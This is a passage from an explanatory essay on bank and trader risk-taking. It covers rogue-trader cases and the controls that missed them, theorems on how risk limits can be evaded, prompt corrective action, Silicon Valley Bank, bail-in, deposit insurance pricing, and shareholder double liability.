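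The manager two levels above Kerviel formally raised Kerviel's reluctance to take vacation on four occasions, but accepted his explanations, which repeatedly mentioned the death of Kerviel's father. Compulsory leave removes the need to judge such explanations. It still might not have exposed Kerviel, because he could have dated his fictitious trades beyond his return or had an accomplice manage them.

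### Asking how the trader made so much money

A manager can estimate what an authorized strategy should earn and investigate if the trader reports much more. This can catch a trader who invents profits, as Leeson did, or makes real ones by taking forbidden risks.

Kerviel reported €43 million of earnings for 2007, about six times his 2006 figure. He attributed €25 million of this to trading for the bank's own account, where his only authorized strategy was to exploit mispriced products sold by competitors. The inspectors later reconstructed that strategy and found that it had earned about €3 million. His managers could have done a rougher version of the same calculation.

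Kerviel's immediate supervisor left in January 2007, and the bank didn't fill the post until April. Kerviel himself approved the March results for his main account, and by the end of that month he had a hidden position of €5.5 billion.

At UBS, Adoboli's desk earned $9 million in all of 2010, then $21 million in the first quarter of 2011 and $52 million in the second. Managers expected some increase because they had raised the desk's risk limits, but revenue grew several times faster than the limits, and they didn't ask why. When the desk exceeded its limits once that summer, its supervisor congratulated it on the day's profit and reminded it to get permission next time.

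This control would miss a trader who hides losses behind ordinary-looking results. It also works only if managers are willing to question profits that make them look good.

### Checking that someone fixed the problem

An internal audit can find a weakness before a trader has done much damage, but it helps only if someone fixes the weakness. Barings' auditors reported on the Singapore office in August 1994, when the bank could probably still have survived the hidden losses. The Reserve Bank of Australia notes that the audit identified many of the weaknesses in the office's controls, but Barings left Leeson in charge of the paperwork.

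In July 2008, after the Société Générale fraud, UBS reviewed its own defenses. The reviewers found that reports on cancelled and altered trades did little to reveal unusual trading, and suggested a separate review of the exchange-traded funds business, where Adoboli's losses later arose. UBS then built a computer system to alert supervisors to suspicious trades, which reviewers considered an improvement in a December 2010 follow-up.

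By the summer of 2011, the system was sending its reports on altered fund trades to the desk's former supervisor. The equivalent reports on futures didn't work until August 26, less than three weeks before UBS discovered the loss, and even then they went only to the traders on the desk. The follow-up review had confirmed that the system existed, but a better test would have been to enter a suspicious trade and see whether the right person called about it.

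External inspectors can make a similar mistake. According to Accountancy Age's *Bank of France governor slams SocGen's controls*, the Bank of France carried out 17 checks on Société Générale in 2006 and 2007, and its governor later called the resulting recommendations "general". Those recommendations didn't cover the products that Kerviel used.

### What a statistical limit can miss

Banks also limit how much risk a trader may take, but these limits are useless if the recorded positions are false. Kerviel's manager properly checked that the desk stayed within its €125 million limit, while fictitious trades hid a position that eventually reached €49 billion. A trader can sometimes get around a statistical limit even when the records are accurate.

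A bet that gains 1 with probability 99.5 percent and otherwise loses 199 breaks even on average. Value at risk at the 99 percent level excludes the worst 1 percent of outcomes, so it shows no loss, even if the bet is made a thousand times larger. Expected shortfall includes the large loss because it is the average loss in that worst 1 percent. Half of those outcomes lose 199 and half gain 1, so the expected shortfall is 99.

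The trader can respond by making the disaster rarer:

| Bet | Average result | 99% VaR | 99% expected shortfall | Average squared loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gain 1, or lose 199 with probability 1 in 200 | 0 | No loss | 99 | 198 |
| Gain 1, or lose 99 with probability 1 in 10,000 | +0.99 | No loss | 0 | 0.98 |
| Gain 1, or lose 9,999 with probability 1 in 1,000,000 | +0.99 | No loss | 0 | 99.98 |

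In the second bet, the worst 1 percent are the worst 100 cases in 10,000. One of them loses 99 and the other 99 each gain 1, so their average, which is the expected shortfall, is zero. The third bet has the same expected shortfall, although its worst loss is about a hundred times larger.

These bets have good average returns, so the trader needs someone who will take the other side at a poor price. The second bet amounts to holding $1 in cash and promising to pay $100 in a disaster. The promise costs the trader one cent on average, but a buyer has to pay $1 for it, a hundred times as much. A buyer might accept that price if they badly wanted insurance against the disaster.

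### Armstrong and Brigo's theorem

*Optimizing S-shaped utility and implications for risk management* (Armstrong and Brigo, 2017) proves that in standard models such opportunities let a trader escape the limit entirely. The proof assumes a complete market, where the trader can buy or sell any quantity of any payoff at a fixed price.

Arrange all possible outcomes along a line from 0 to 1, starting with the ones that cost most to insure relative to their probability. Let *f*(*x*) be the trader's payoff in outcome *x*, and let *q*(*x*) be the price of insuring that outcome divided by its probability (ignoring interest). The trader chooses a payoff that rises along the line, to maximize

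∫₀¹ *u*(*f*(*x*)) d*x*,

subject to a budget *C* and a limit on expected shortfall:

∫₀¹ *f*(*x*)*q*(*x*) d*x* ≤ *C* and (1/*p*) ∫₀ᵖ *f*(*x*) d*x* ≥ *L*.

Here *u* measures the trader's satisfaction with a payoff. The second condition requires the average payoff in the worst fraction *p* of cases to be at least *L*.

The theorem has two conditions. The first is that the trader cares relatively little about extreme losses: for all large enough losses,

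*u*(*x*) > −*c*|*x*|^η, with *c* > 0 and 0 < η < 1.

The pain then grows more slowly than the loss. This holds for the prospect theory formula used earlier, where η was 0.88, and for a trader who can lose only a job and a reputation. The second condition is that *q*(*x*) → ∞ as *x* → 0, which means that the price of insurance against a disaster, relative to its probability, rises without limit as the disaster becomes rarer. The Black–Scholes model meets this condition whenever the stock's expected return is above the safe interest rate.

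If both conditions hold, the trader can approach sup *u*, the highest satisfaction that *u* allows, with or without the limit on expected shortfall. Value at risk is a weaker limit, so it fails too.

The proof uses bets like those in the table, where the trader collects a fixed gain in almost every outcome and takes a loss with probability α. As α shrinks, the loss grows roughly in proportion to 1/α, so expected shortfall stays within the limit. The trader's average pain is roughly proportional to α × (1/α)^η, or α^(1−η), which approaches zero. The price of disaster insurance rises fast enough as α shrinks to fund the fixed gain, however large it is.

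An accurate £10 million limit on expected shortfall still rules out any bet that loses more than £10 million on average, because the average over all outcomes can't be worse than the average over the worst 1 percent. But it doesn't cap the size of a rare loss, which could ruin the bank. And if the bank underestimates the chance of disaster, a bet that seems good on average may be terrible.

### What real markets change

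The theorem can require unrealistic trades. For example, a stock might have an expected return of 15 percent a year and a volatility of 25 percent, with an interest rate of zero. For the Black–Scholes price of one-year disaster insurance to be a hundred times its average payout, the probability of the disaster has to be about 1 in 500 trillion. The trader would have to promise to pay trillions of times the hoped-for gain, and nobody would buy that promise because no bank could keep it.

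In a later paper, *The ineffectiveness of coherent risk measures*, Armstrong and Brigo (2020) drop the assumption of a complete market. If a trader can choose only among assets with normally distributed returns, a 99 percent expected shortfall limit fails only when the best available portfolio's expected return exceeds the safe rate by more than 2.665 times the portfolio's volatility. They consider this unrealistic over periods of a year or less.

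The results were less comforting for options on the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, because whether the limit worked depended heavily on how the bank estimated the probability of a crash. Under two plausible models that allowed for frequent extreme moves, a limit on expected shortfall failed even when it covered only a very small fraction of the worst cases. The theorem's conclusion therefore doesn't depend only on an idealized market.

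The 2020 paper still assumes that the trader can trade unlimited amounts without moving the price. In practice, someone who keeps selling crash insurance will push its price down, and buyers will eventually worry about whether the seller can pay. These obstacles limit the damage, but a trader could ruin a bank before running into them.

### Limits that apply all the time

So far the limit has applied only to the final outcome, but banks generally check a trader's risk at least daily. In *The importance of dynamic risk constraints for limited liability operators*, Armstrong, Brigo and Tse (2020) model a bank that checks it continuously. The trader can hold a safe bond and one stock, which follows the Black–Scholes model. At every moment, the bank calculates the value at risk or expected shortfall over a short period ahead, assuming the trader's position stays the same.

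A cap on position size can work because a trader who tries to reproduce the bets in the table by buying and selling the stock might need an enormous holding near the end. A cap also interrupts a doubling strategy. If the largest permitted stake is 64, a gambler who starts with 1 and doubles after each loss is down 127 after seven losses in a row and can't win it all back with the next bet.

The limit reduces what the trader can achieve if and only if

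|μ − *r*|/σ < *M*,

where μ is the stock's expected return, *r* the safe interest rate and σ the volatility. For 99 percent expected shortfall and an interest rate of zero, *M* is about 2.67/√Δ, where Δ is the period the bank looks ahead, in years. With the paper's example of 30 trading days, *M* is about 7.7. The stock in the example has a ratio of only 0.6, so the limit easily works. If the bank sets the limit at 1, the trader can buy at most about 4.7 of stock.

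Raising the limit to 100 would raise the cap to 470. The limit would still be effective in the theorem's sense, because it reduces what the trader can achieve, but it might be far too loose to protect the bank. In one of the paper's examples, a cautious manager would prefer no trading once the limit exceeded about 130 percent of the starting capital. A limit also doesn't remove the motive to gamble. In the paper's simulations, a losing trader generally takes the largest position allowed.

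Derivatives can defeat even a continuous limit if a trader can always buy any derivative at the Black–Scholes price. The trader can choose one whose possible loss is too rare to breach the limit, then swap it for another that passes if the market moves and the risk approaches the limit. Armstrong and colleagues prove that, under this pricing assumption, the trader can keep this up with a finite number of swaps.

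They suggest capping a risk measure that penalizes large losses more than proportionally. Expected shortfall treats the second and third bets as equally safe, but the average squared loss, in the last column of the table, is about a hundred times higher for the third. They also suggest stress tests, which estimate what a position would lose in a specified disaster, however unlikely. A bank that wants a simpler safeguard could ban some traders from selling options, since a position cap works much better on a trader who can hold only the stock.

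### An amnesty for early disclosure

A bank could weaken a losing trader's motive to keep gambling by promising that anyone who reports an unauthorized loss promptly, before someone else finds it, will keep their job.

How generous would the promise have to be? Suppose that keeping the job is worth 1 to the trader and getting caught is worth −2, because it brings prison as well as dismissal. As in the earlier Barings example, the trader makes fair bets until the hidden loss is either zero or £350 million. If the loss starts at £20 million, gambling is worth

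(33/35) × 1 − (2/35) × 2 = 0.83.

Without an amnesty, confessing is also worth −2, so the trader gambles. To get a confession, an amnesty would have to leave the trader with at least 83 percent of the job's value, which is almost complete forgiveness. If the loss has already reached £200 million, gambling is worth −0.71, and the trader would confess even if the amnesty offered only dismissal without prison. (A bank can't promise that by itself, because prosecutors decide whom to charge.) So the bank has to be most generous when the loss is small, which is also when a confession would save it the most.

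But an amnesty also insures the trader against a losing bet. Suppose a trader who receives 10 percent of reported profits makes an unauthorized bet to win or lose £1 million with equal probability. The trader gets a £100,000 bonus if the bet wins, and can confess and pay nothing if it loses. To discourage this, the bank could offer the amnesty only once per person, set a deadline of a day or two, and refuse to pay bonuses on unauthorized gains. It should also have someone else close the position.

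The evidence from these cases is indirect. In July 2005, Kerviel's manager discovered that he had kept an unauthorized position of about €10 million in shares of the insurer Allianz overnight. The manager reprimanded him informally but didn't find the fictitious trades that hid the position, and Kerviel continued his unauthorized trading. This suggests that forgiving someone without a full investigation is risky, but it doesn't test an amnesty, because Kerviel hadn't come forward. Klein's case at Macquarie is more encouraging, because he feared disappointing his supervisors and so might have accepted a safe way to tell them.

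A large bank could test the idea by offering an amnesty on some trading desks and not others. If the amnesty works, traders on the desks that have it should report losses sooner, while the losses are smaller, without making more unauthorized bets.

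## Capital rules and early closure

An employer can take away a losing trader's account, but a bank's owners have no employer, so the job falls to regulators. Regulators have two main tools. A capital requirement makes the owners keep a minimum amount of their own money in the bank. Early closure takes the bank away from the owners before that money runs out.

### Why zero is too late

In the worked example, the owner of a bank with debts of 100 takes the bad bet whenever the assets are worth less than 106. Suppose the law closes a bank only when its equity reaches zero. A bank whose assets fall from 110 to 105 stays open, and its owner bets. Four times in five the assets fall to 79, and the regulator closes a bank that is 21 short of its debts. If the regulator had taken over at 106, the insurer would have lost nothing, as long as someone would pay 106 for the assets.

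A capital requirement keeps the owner further from the point where the bet becomes attractive. An owner who starts with equity of 10 can lose 4 before reaching it. After losing 5, the owner could put in another 5 to get back to 110, but that would leave them only 5 better off than walking away, and betting is worth 5.8. So the regulator has to make adding new capital a condition of keeping the bank.

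The right trigger varies from bank to bank. If the owner also has a charter worth 4 and can keep it by being careful, the break-even point drops from 106 to 102. A more tempting long shot would raise the break-even point. Regulators can't calculate the right trigger for every bank, so the law uses a few standard levels.

### The steps in the 1991 law

The GAO's *Bank Supervision* (1991) examined 72 cases of banks struggling to meet minimum capital standards. In about half of them, the regulators' efforts neither raised the bank's capital nor fixed the underlying problem. Regulators had a wide choice of penalties, but they preferred to work informally with the banks. That December, Congress passed prompt corrective action rules, which require regulators to take specified steps as a bank's capital falls below set levels, ending in closure.

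The rules use two kinds of ratio. The leverage ratio divides capital by all the bank's assets. Risk-based ratios give safer assets less weight, so $100 of ordinary business loans counts in full and $100 of US government bonds doesn't count at all. These are the main thresholds for national banks in the eCFR's *Prompt Corrective Action* (2013), part of the government's online edition of its regulations, as of June 2026:

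| Category | Total capital / risk-weighted assets | Leverage ratio | Main consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well capitalized | 10% or more | 5% or more | None |
| Adequately capitalized | 8% or more | 4% or more | Limits on brokered deposits |
| Undercapitalized | Below 8% | Below 4% | Recovery plan, limits on growth |
| Significantly undercapitalized | Below 6% | Below 3% | Regulator must intervene |
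| Critically undercapitalized | Not used | Tangible equity of 2% of assets or less | Closure, normally within 90 days |

Failing any one test puts a bank in a lower category. Two other risk-based ratios, which use narrower definitions of capital, work the same way. Regulators tightened this part of the system in 2013.

Most changes since then have loosened it. Banks owned by the largest American groups had to meet an extra test, 6 percent on a broader leverage measure, to count as well capitalized, but a rule published in December 2025 removed it. A bank with less than $10 billion in assets can choose to meet a single leverage ratio instead of the risk-based tests. The FDIC's *Prompt Corrective Action* (2024), a chapter of its manual, gives that ratio as 9 percent, and in November 2025 regulators proposed cutting it to 8 percent.

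The U.S. Code's *Title 12—Banks and Banking* sets out the steps. No bank may pay a dividend that would leave it undercapitalized. A bank that becomes undercapitalized generally has 45 days to submit a plan for rebuilding its capital, and the regulator can't accept a plan that would appreciably increase the bank's risk. Any parent company must guarantee the plan, up to 5 percent of the bank's assets. Until the regulator accepts the plan, the bank can't grow and generally can't open branches or enter new lines of business.

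Once a bank is significantly undercapitalized, the regulator must take at least one action from a list that includes making the bank sell new shares, merge, shrink or dismiss its executives. The regulator must also stop the bank from paying higher interest on deposits than other banks in its region, unless the regulator finds that this wouldn't help. Most of these rules target practices of thrifts in the 1980s.

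When a bank's tangible equity falls to 2 percent of assets, the regulator has 90 days to put it into receivership or a similar form of official control. The regulator can take a different action only if the FDIC agrees and the regulator records why that action is better. It must renew this decision every 90 days. If the bank's tangible equity still averages 2 percent of assets or less during the quarter that begins after 270 days, the regulator must appoint a receiver. The only exception requires the heads of both agencies to certify that the bank is viable.

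In the worked example, the 2 percent trigger corresponds to assets of about 102, and the bank becomes undercapitalized at about 104. Both are below 106, and even a well-capitalized bank with assets of 105.5 would take the bet. So preventing gambling before closure depends heavily on the law's restrictions.

### Taking the decision away from officials

Deposit insurance removed most of the runs that used to close insolvent banks, as Correia and colleagues explain in *Bank Failures*. Supervisors now usually decide when a bank fails, so they have more freedom to delay closing it.

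In Kane's model, officials cover up an insolvency when they have a good enough chance of leaving their jobs before the collapse. Fixed deadlines and the need for the FDIC's written agreement reduce that chance. If a failure costs the insurance fund more than $50 million, an inspector general must review how the regulator supervised the bank, and anyone can request the report.

The law also makes it easier for officials to close a bank, because they can tell angry owners and politicians that they had no choice. Regulators told the GAO that this helps state officials in particular, because they often face heavy pressure to keep a bank open.

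But officials still influence the equity figure that triggers the deadline. Correia, Luck and Verner (2025), in *Supervising Failing Banks*, found that closure typically depends on a bank's recorded equity, which depends partly on how firmly supervisors make the bank recognize its losses. Using differences in strictness during the global financial crisis, they found that stricter supervision led to lower recorded equity, faster closure and lower costs for the FDIC. A regulator who wants to delay closure can therefore accept a generous valuation and avoid triggering the deadline.

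### The record after 2007

The law faced its first serious test in the financial crisis. The GAO's *Bank Regulation* (2011) tracked the 569 banks that fell into the bottom three categories between January 2006 and September 2010:

| Position in September 2010 | Banks |
|---|---|
| Failed | 270 |
| Open, but undercapitalized or on the FDIC's list of problem banks | 223 |
| Dissolved at little or no cost to the insurer | 46 |
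| Open and out of trouble | 30 |

All 270 failures cost the insurance fund money, and the median loss was 27.7 percent of the bank's assets. Another 25 banks failed without first falling into those categories, and their median loss was 29.1 percent. The GAO estimated that going through the process reduced losses by 1 to 3 percentage points after controlling for the banks' condition, but the difference was not statistically significant.

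This is weaker evidence against the law than it looks, because the 25 banks were subject to the same law, and the prospect of restrictions may have already led them to hold more capital. A comparison with the crisis before the law took effect is more useful.

Balla, Fessenden and colleagues (2015), in *Did Banking Reforms of the Early 1990s Fail?*, report such a comparison for small and midsize commercial banks:

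| | 1986–92 | 2007–13 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of banks that failed | 5.6% | 4.6% |
| Average capital ratio just before failure | −2% | +1.5% |
| FDIC's loss as a share of failed banks' assets | 14% | 24% |

Regulators did close banks earlier, judging by the banks' accounts, but the losses were larger. If a bank fails with recorded assets of 100 and debts of 98.5, and the FDIC loses 24, then the FDIC has recovered only about 74.5 from those assets, after costs. Property prices had fallen much faster than banks had written down their loans.

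The capital requirements seem to have worked better than the closure rule. Average capital rose from 8.5 percent in the 1980s to 11 percent before the second crisis, which was much more severe. Balla and colleagues estimate that 11.6 percent of banks like those of 1985 would have failed in the second crisis, rather than 4.6 percent. The two groups differed in other ways, but the later banks had made far more of the risky property loans, so capital is the most likely reason they did better.

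Regulators waited for banks' accounts to show their losses. Cole and White (2017), in *When time is not on our side*, estimate that the delay in closing 433 banks cost up to $18.5 billion, or 37 percent of the FDIC's total cost for these banks. They recommend a capital ratio that counts bad loans against a bank before it has recorded the losses. By their alternative measures, the banks fell below the 2 percent threshold an average of 12 to 18 months before they closed.

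Regulators often knew that a bank was in trouble well before it failed. Of 252 failed banks that the GAO reviewed, 82.5 percent had been on a regulator's watch list in the two years before they failed. The median time from listing to failure was 631 days. In many cases, regulators still took no enforcement action, or took it just before the bank failed or became undercapitalized. The law had removed their discretion only at the end of a bank's decline.

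An earlier trigger would catch more healthy banks by mistake. The GAO built a model that also used earnings, bad loans, cash-like assets and unstable funding. In early 2008, its estimates of the chance of failure within a year averaged 20 percent for banks that would later fail without becoming undercapitalized, compared with about 3 percent for healthy banks. If the model is accurate, closing every bank with a 20 percent risk would mean closing four that would have survived the year for each one that would have failed. The warning is useful, but it is a much better reason to stop dividends or growth than to close a bank.

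### Silicon Valley Bank

A trigger based on bad loans would have missed Silicon Valley Bank, because much of its money was in bonds that were almost certain to be repaid. At the end of 2022 its leverage ratio was about 8 percent, above the 5 percent needed to count as well capitalized.

The bank classed most of its bonds as held to maturity, so about $15 billion of market losses on them appeared only in a footnote. Its parent company's total equity was about $16 billion. Deducting those losses would have left equity of less than 1 percent of assets, well below the trigger for closure.

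On March 8, 2023, the bank announced that it had sold other bonds at a loss of $1.8 billion and needed new capital. Depositors withdrew $42 billion the next day. Regulators closed the bank on March 10, without it having passed through any of the steps between well capitalized and closed.

The market loss alone may overstate how weak the bank was in 2022, because its low-interest deposits became more valuable to it as rates rose. But most of those deposits were uninsured, and depositors could withdraw them quickly.

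There were other warnings. According to the GAO's *Bank Supervision* (2024), Silicon Valley Bank's assets grew by 198 percent between 2019 and 2021, while the median growth among a group of similar banks was 33 percent. Regulators had noted problems at Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank, which failed the same weekend, as early as 2018, but they never took enforcement action. The Federal Reserve's procedures often gave examiners no measurable test for when to take stronger action.

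The GAO asked Congress to add triggers based on dangers such as interest-rate risk or concentrated lending. It had made a similar recommendation to regulators in 2011, but they raised the capital thresholds without adding other triggers. Congress had not acted by February 2026, and in August the Federal Reserve was still reviewing its procedures.

The GAO first reported that the two failures might cost the insurance fund $22.5 billion. In November 2024, it reported an estimated net loss of $3.2 billion (GAO 2024). Most of the difference probably comes from a special charge that the FDIC imposed on other banks.

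### The case against closing banks early

Closing a bank can itself destroy value. A buyer with only a weekend to inspect thousands of loans will offer less than they are worth to a lender who knows the borrowers.

Suppose a bank has assets worth 103 and debts of 100, but a receiver can recover only 90 percent of the assets' value. Closing the bank now recovers 92.7, so the insurer loses 7.3. If the regulator leaves it open and the owner takes the bet, there is an 80 percent chance that the assets fall to 77. The receiver would then recover 69.3, so the insurer's average loss is 0.8 × 30.7, or about 24.6. Assume that if the owner is careful, the bank survives and costs the insurer nothing. Closing the bank is cheaper only if the chance that the owner will take the bet is above 7.3/24.6, or about 30 percent.

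Most distressed banks don't seem to gamble, which is a serious objection to closing all of them. The objection is weaker for banks near the legal trigger, because many careful banks at that point fail too. In the GAO's data, only 76 of the 569 banks had recovered or dissolved cheaply by September 2010, though many others might have recovered later. The distressed banks that Ben-David and colleagues studied survived more often, but many had far more than 2 percent equity. A higher trigger would close more banks that could have recovered.

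The threat of closure can also make recovery harder. Some of the people the GAO consulted said investors may refuse to put money into a weak bank because closure would wipe out their investment.

Closures also cluster in time. Fewer than 10 banks a quarter were undercapitalized in 2006, but 222 were at the end of 2009. In 2010, 157 banks failed. Each closure adds to the assets for sale when healthy buyers are scarce. The insurance fund fell from about $51 billion in early 2007 to negative $21 billion at the end of 2009. The FDIC could still close banks because it could collect premiums in advance and borrow from the Treasury, and it kept doing so.

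Economic theory doesn't always favor fast intervention either. *Optimal forbearance of bank resolution* models a regulator who watches uninsured depositors withdraw after bad news and must decide when to step in. In the model, stepping in quickly can't both minimize public losses and be the best policy overall.

Governments often delay closures to protect lending. Correia and colleagues found that strict supervision can reduce credit, but the benefit of waiting may be temporary. *Does Going Easy on Distressed Banks Help the Macroeconomy?* compares American states during the thrift crisis. States with more forbearance had more lending and property activity at first, then larger falls in credit, property and output growth after 1989. The paper estimates that stricter policy could have avoided the 1990–91 recession. This estimate is harder to believe than the pattern of boom and bust, because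 it concludes a lot from differences between states and the method relies on where a type of bank charter had spread in the 1800s.

### Keeping the bank open under new owners

Before deposit insurance, American banks in a panic could jointly suspend withdrawals instead of closing or carrying on as usual. Examiners and other banks then checked their books, and the solvent banks reopened. Correia and colleagues credit this practice with saving sound banks, though the suspensions could disrupt the local economy.

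Modern resolution planning also tries to separate what happens to a bank from what happens to its owners. The 2010 Dodd–Frank Act requires the largest American banks to write plans, often called living wills, for how they could fail without a public rescue. A plan identifies which parts of the bank must keep running and how the rest could be sold or wound down. Regulators can reject a plan, and in 2016 they found the plans of five of the eight largest banks not credible.

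Bail-in means turning some of a failing bank's debt into equity. Suppose a bank has assets of 96, deposits of 88 and bonds of 12. It is 4 short. The regulator cancels the old shares and gives the bondholders new ones in place of their bonds:

| | Before | After bail-in |
|---|---|---|
| Assets | 96 | 96 |
| Deposits | 88 | 88 |
| Bonds | 12 | 0 |
| Equity | −4 | 8 |

The bondholders have lost 4, the depositors have lost nothing, and nobody has had to sell loans in a hurry. The new owners also have a reason to be careful, because the bad bet is now worth 0.2 × (120 − 88), or 6.4, to them, compared with 8 if they decline it.

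Bail-in avoids some of the cost of closure, so a regulator should be less reluctant to act early. But it still depends on accurate accounts. If the assets are really worth 84, converting all the bonds leaves the bank insolvent, and its new owners have the same incentive to gamble as the old ones. The bondholders must also be able to absorb the loss. If they are other banks, bail-in may just move the problem to them.

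The clearest success so far came in June 2017, when Banco Popular, a Spanish bank, ran short of cash. European authorities wiped out its shareholders and junior bondholders overnight and sold the bank to Santander for one euro. Depositors kept their money, and the bank opened the next morning. But this worked partly because a strong buyer was ready, and the authorities didn't touch the senior bonds.

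In 2013, Cypriot authorities converted 47.5 percent of uninsured deposits at the country's largest bank into shares. This recapitalized the bank, but few governments would want to do the same to ordinary businesses' deposits.

Credit Suisse was the best opportunity to test bail-in on a global bank. It had a resolution plan and plenty of debt that the Swiss authorities could have converted into shares. Instead, in March 2023 they arranged a sale to UBS, with public guarantees. They wiped out about 16 billion Swiss francs of one class of bonds while shareholders received about 3 billion, although shareholders usually take losses before bondholders. In October 2025 a Swiss court ruled that wiping out the bonds had been unlawful. No government has yet used a full bail-in, including senior bonds, on one of the world's largest banks.

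## Making owners and managers bear the loss

Capital rules and early closure work by keeping enough of the owners' money in the bank. Governments can also make the gamble more expensive for the people who choose it. An insurer can charge more for risk, or the law can make shareholders and managers pay out of their own pockets when a bank fails.

### Premiums that rise with risk

A fair insurance premium equals the insurer's expected loss, which is the chance that the bank fails times what the failure would cost the insurer. Suppose a bank with $100 million of insured deposits has a 1 percent chance of failing within a year, and a failure would cost the insurer $20 million. The fair premium is $200,000, or 20 cents per $100 of insured deposits. If riskier loans would raise the chance of failure to 5 percent, the premium should rise to $1 million, and an owner who expects this increase has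 a reason not to make those loans.

The 1991 law that created prompt corrective action also required the FDIC to base premiums on risk. Setting them accurately is difficult. *Deposit Insurance is Not Fair* estimates that historical premiums differed from the fair rate by more than 3 cents per $100 on average, when the average premium was less than 7 cents.

Deposit insurance is hard to price fairly, partly because a bank knows more about its loans than the insurer does. *Is Fairly Priced Deposit Insurance Possible?* argues that in a competitive, deregulated market, this generally makes fair pricing impossible unless the government subsidizes deposits. Freixas and Rochet (1995), in *Fair pricing of deposit insurance*, reply that fair pricing becomes possible once banks have a real economic reason to manage the public's deposits. But they still think it is undesirable, because the insurer knows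 less than the bank.

Charging a weak bank more can also backfire. In the worked example, the owner of a solvent bank with debts of 100 takes the bet (a 0.2 chance of gaining 24, otherwise a loss of 26) if the assets are below 106. With assets of 107, declining is worth 7 to the owner and betting is worth 6.2, so the owner declines. If the insurer then decides that the bank looks weak and charges it 2, the assets fall to 105. Declining is now worth 5 and betting is worth 5.8, so the owner bets.

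To deter the bet, the insurer has to charge for the bet itself. At 105, an extra charge of just over 4, due only if the owner bets, would be enough. At 96, the charge would have to be 20, everything the owner could win, because an insolvent bank's owner pays it only after a win. After a loss, the charge comes out of assets that the insurer was about to take over anyway.

Banks can also avoid a premium that applies only to deposits. Some American banks that faced higher premiums replaced deposits with loans from the Federal Home Loan Banks, which at the time carried no premium.

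### Double liability

Before federal deposit insurance, most American bank shareholders had double liability. If their bank failed and couldn't pay its creditors, they lost their investment and could also owe up to the par value of their shares, the face value printed on them. Someone with a single $100 share might have to find another $100. Congress applied this rule to national banks in 1864. By 1929, 38 states had the same rule or a stricter one for the banks they chartered, according to Mitchener and Richardson (2013), in *Does "Skin in the Game" Reduce Risk Taking?*

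Suppose the shares in the worked example have a par value of 10. With assets of 105, declining is still worth 5, but a losing bet now costs the owner 10, so betting is worth

0.2 × 29 − 0.8 × 10 = −2.2.

The owner declines. Each dollar of extra liability lowers the break-even point by a dollar, so it falls from 106 to 96. Higher capital requirements would affect the owner's choice similarly, but the capital would be in the bank before it failed and could absorb losses.

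When assets fall below 96, the owner again prefers to gamble. With assets of 92, the owner already owes 8 if the bank closes, and a losing bet would add only 2 to that. Declining the bet is worth −8 to the owner, and taking it is worth −4.8.

Double liability also gives owners a reason to close a weak bank while it can still pay everyone it owes. *Shareholder Double Liability and Depositor Losses in Failed National Banks* (Tufts and Tufts, 2021) reports that 5,907 of the 14,394 national banks chartered by 1937 had gone into voluntary liquidation. Some researchers credit double liability for this, though a bank can also liquidate voluntarily for reasons unrelated to risk.

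Collecting the money was harder. Receivers billed shareholders for $181 million and got $95 million, or 52 percent. If the owner in the example expected to pay only 52 percent of the 10, the break-even point would be about 101, and some solvent banks would gamble again. Some insiders "sold" their shares to associates who had no money, and the courts had to decide whether the sellers still owed the assessment.

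### Whether it made banks safer

*The impact of contingent liability on commercial bank risk taking* (Esty, 1998) is the study closest to gambling for resurrection. It covers 84 state-chartered banks in California, Illinois and Missouri from 1900 to 1915. Shareholders' liability was unlimited in California and limited in Missouri. Banks under stricter liability rules had less volatile assets and shares, and held a smaller proportion of risky assets. They were also less likely to add risky assets when their net worth fell, which is when the temptation to gamble should be greatest. But other differences between the three states might explain these results.

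*For Richer, for Poorer* (Koudijs, Salisbury and Sran, 2021) compares bankers in New England between 1867 and 1880 who had married before and after new marital property laws. The laws protected wives' property from creditors, but only in new marriages, so bankers who married after a law had less to lose. Their banks had more debt relative to capital, delayed recognizing losses, and made more risky and fraudulent loans. They also lost more capital and deposits in the depression of 1873 to 1878. The effects were largest for the bankers whose liability had fallen the most. Bankers are unlikely to have chosen their wedding dates to suit their banks' lending, so this is fairly good evidence that personal liability made them more careful.

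Grossman (2001), in *Double Liability and Bank Risk Taking*, compared American states from 1892 to 1930 and found that double liability reduced risk-taking. States with double liability had fewer bank failures in normal times but more in crises, especially in 1930.

A later study of individual banks found a result more favorable to double liability during the Great Depression. *Shareholder Liability and Bank Failure* (Aldunate, Jenter and colleagues, 2021) compared about 4,200 state banks of similar size in neighboring states within the same Federal Reserve district. It used national banks, which had double liability everywhere, to control for local conditions. State banks with limited liability were 29 percent more likely than those with double liability to get into distress, which includes suspensions, takeovers and emergency share issues. They were 20 percent more likely to close permanently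 and 69 percent more likely to end in a takeover.

In 1928 the limited-liability banks were not borrowing more or holding less cash. They may have already made riskier loans, or started gambling only after their first losses. The data can't separate these two explanations. Nervous depositors may also have run on these banks more often.

Anderson, Barth and Choi (2018), in *Reducing Moral Hazard at the Expense of Market Discipline*, are more skeptical. They compared banks in New York, where state banks had double liability, with banks in New Jersey, where state banks did not. They found no significant difference in the banks' ratios of cash or equity to assets before the Depression. During the Depression, limited-liability banks lost an extra 2.75 percent of their deposits every six months. Anderson and colleagues argue that depositors protected by double liability watched their banks less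 closely, and that this may have cancelled out the owners' extra caution.

Aldunate and colleagues interpret the same kind of withdrawals as a sign that limited-liability banks were in worse shape. Their interpretation is more convincing because they have direct evidence on failures, whereas ratios of cash and equity are a poor guide to the quality of a bank's loans. Double liability probably restrained owners, but not enough to protect depositors in a depression.

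### Why double liability disappeared

In the early 1930s, receivers sent bills to thousands of shareholders who were already in financial trouble. Many had bought their shares in the boom of the 1920s or inherited them, and had no say in how their bank was run. Mitchener and Richardson add that double liability discouraged investors from putting new money into weak banks, just when policymakers wanted them to. Federal deposit insurance also gave depositors better protection than a claim on a bankrupt shareholder.

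Congress exempted new national bank shares from double liability in 1933 and let national banks end it for existing shares from July 1937. In 1953 it formally abolished what was left of the rule. The repeal does not imply that double liability had failed to make owners careful.

Shareholder liability also declined in Britain. In a 2024 study summarized by LSE, Bogle, Campbell and colleagues found that insurers were more likely to reduce it as they grew, because they could point to their size as a source of safety. The researchers speculate that the same was true of British banks, which ended it in the mid-1950s.

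### Paying managers so that they share the loss

Double liability made managers bear losses because they usually owned a lot of their bank's shares. At a large modern bank they own a small fraction, so regulators try to make them bear losses through their pay. Deferral means holding back part of a bonus for several years, so the bank can cancel it if the profits it rewarded turn out to be false. Clawback means recovering a bonus after paying it, which is harder because the manager may have spent it.

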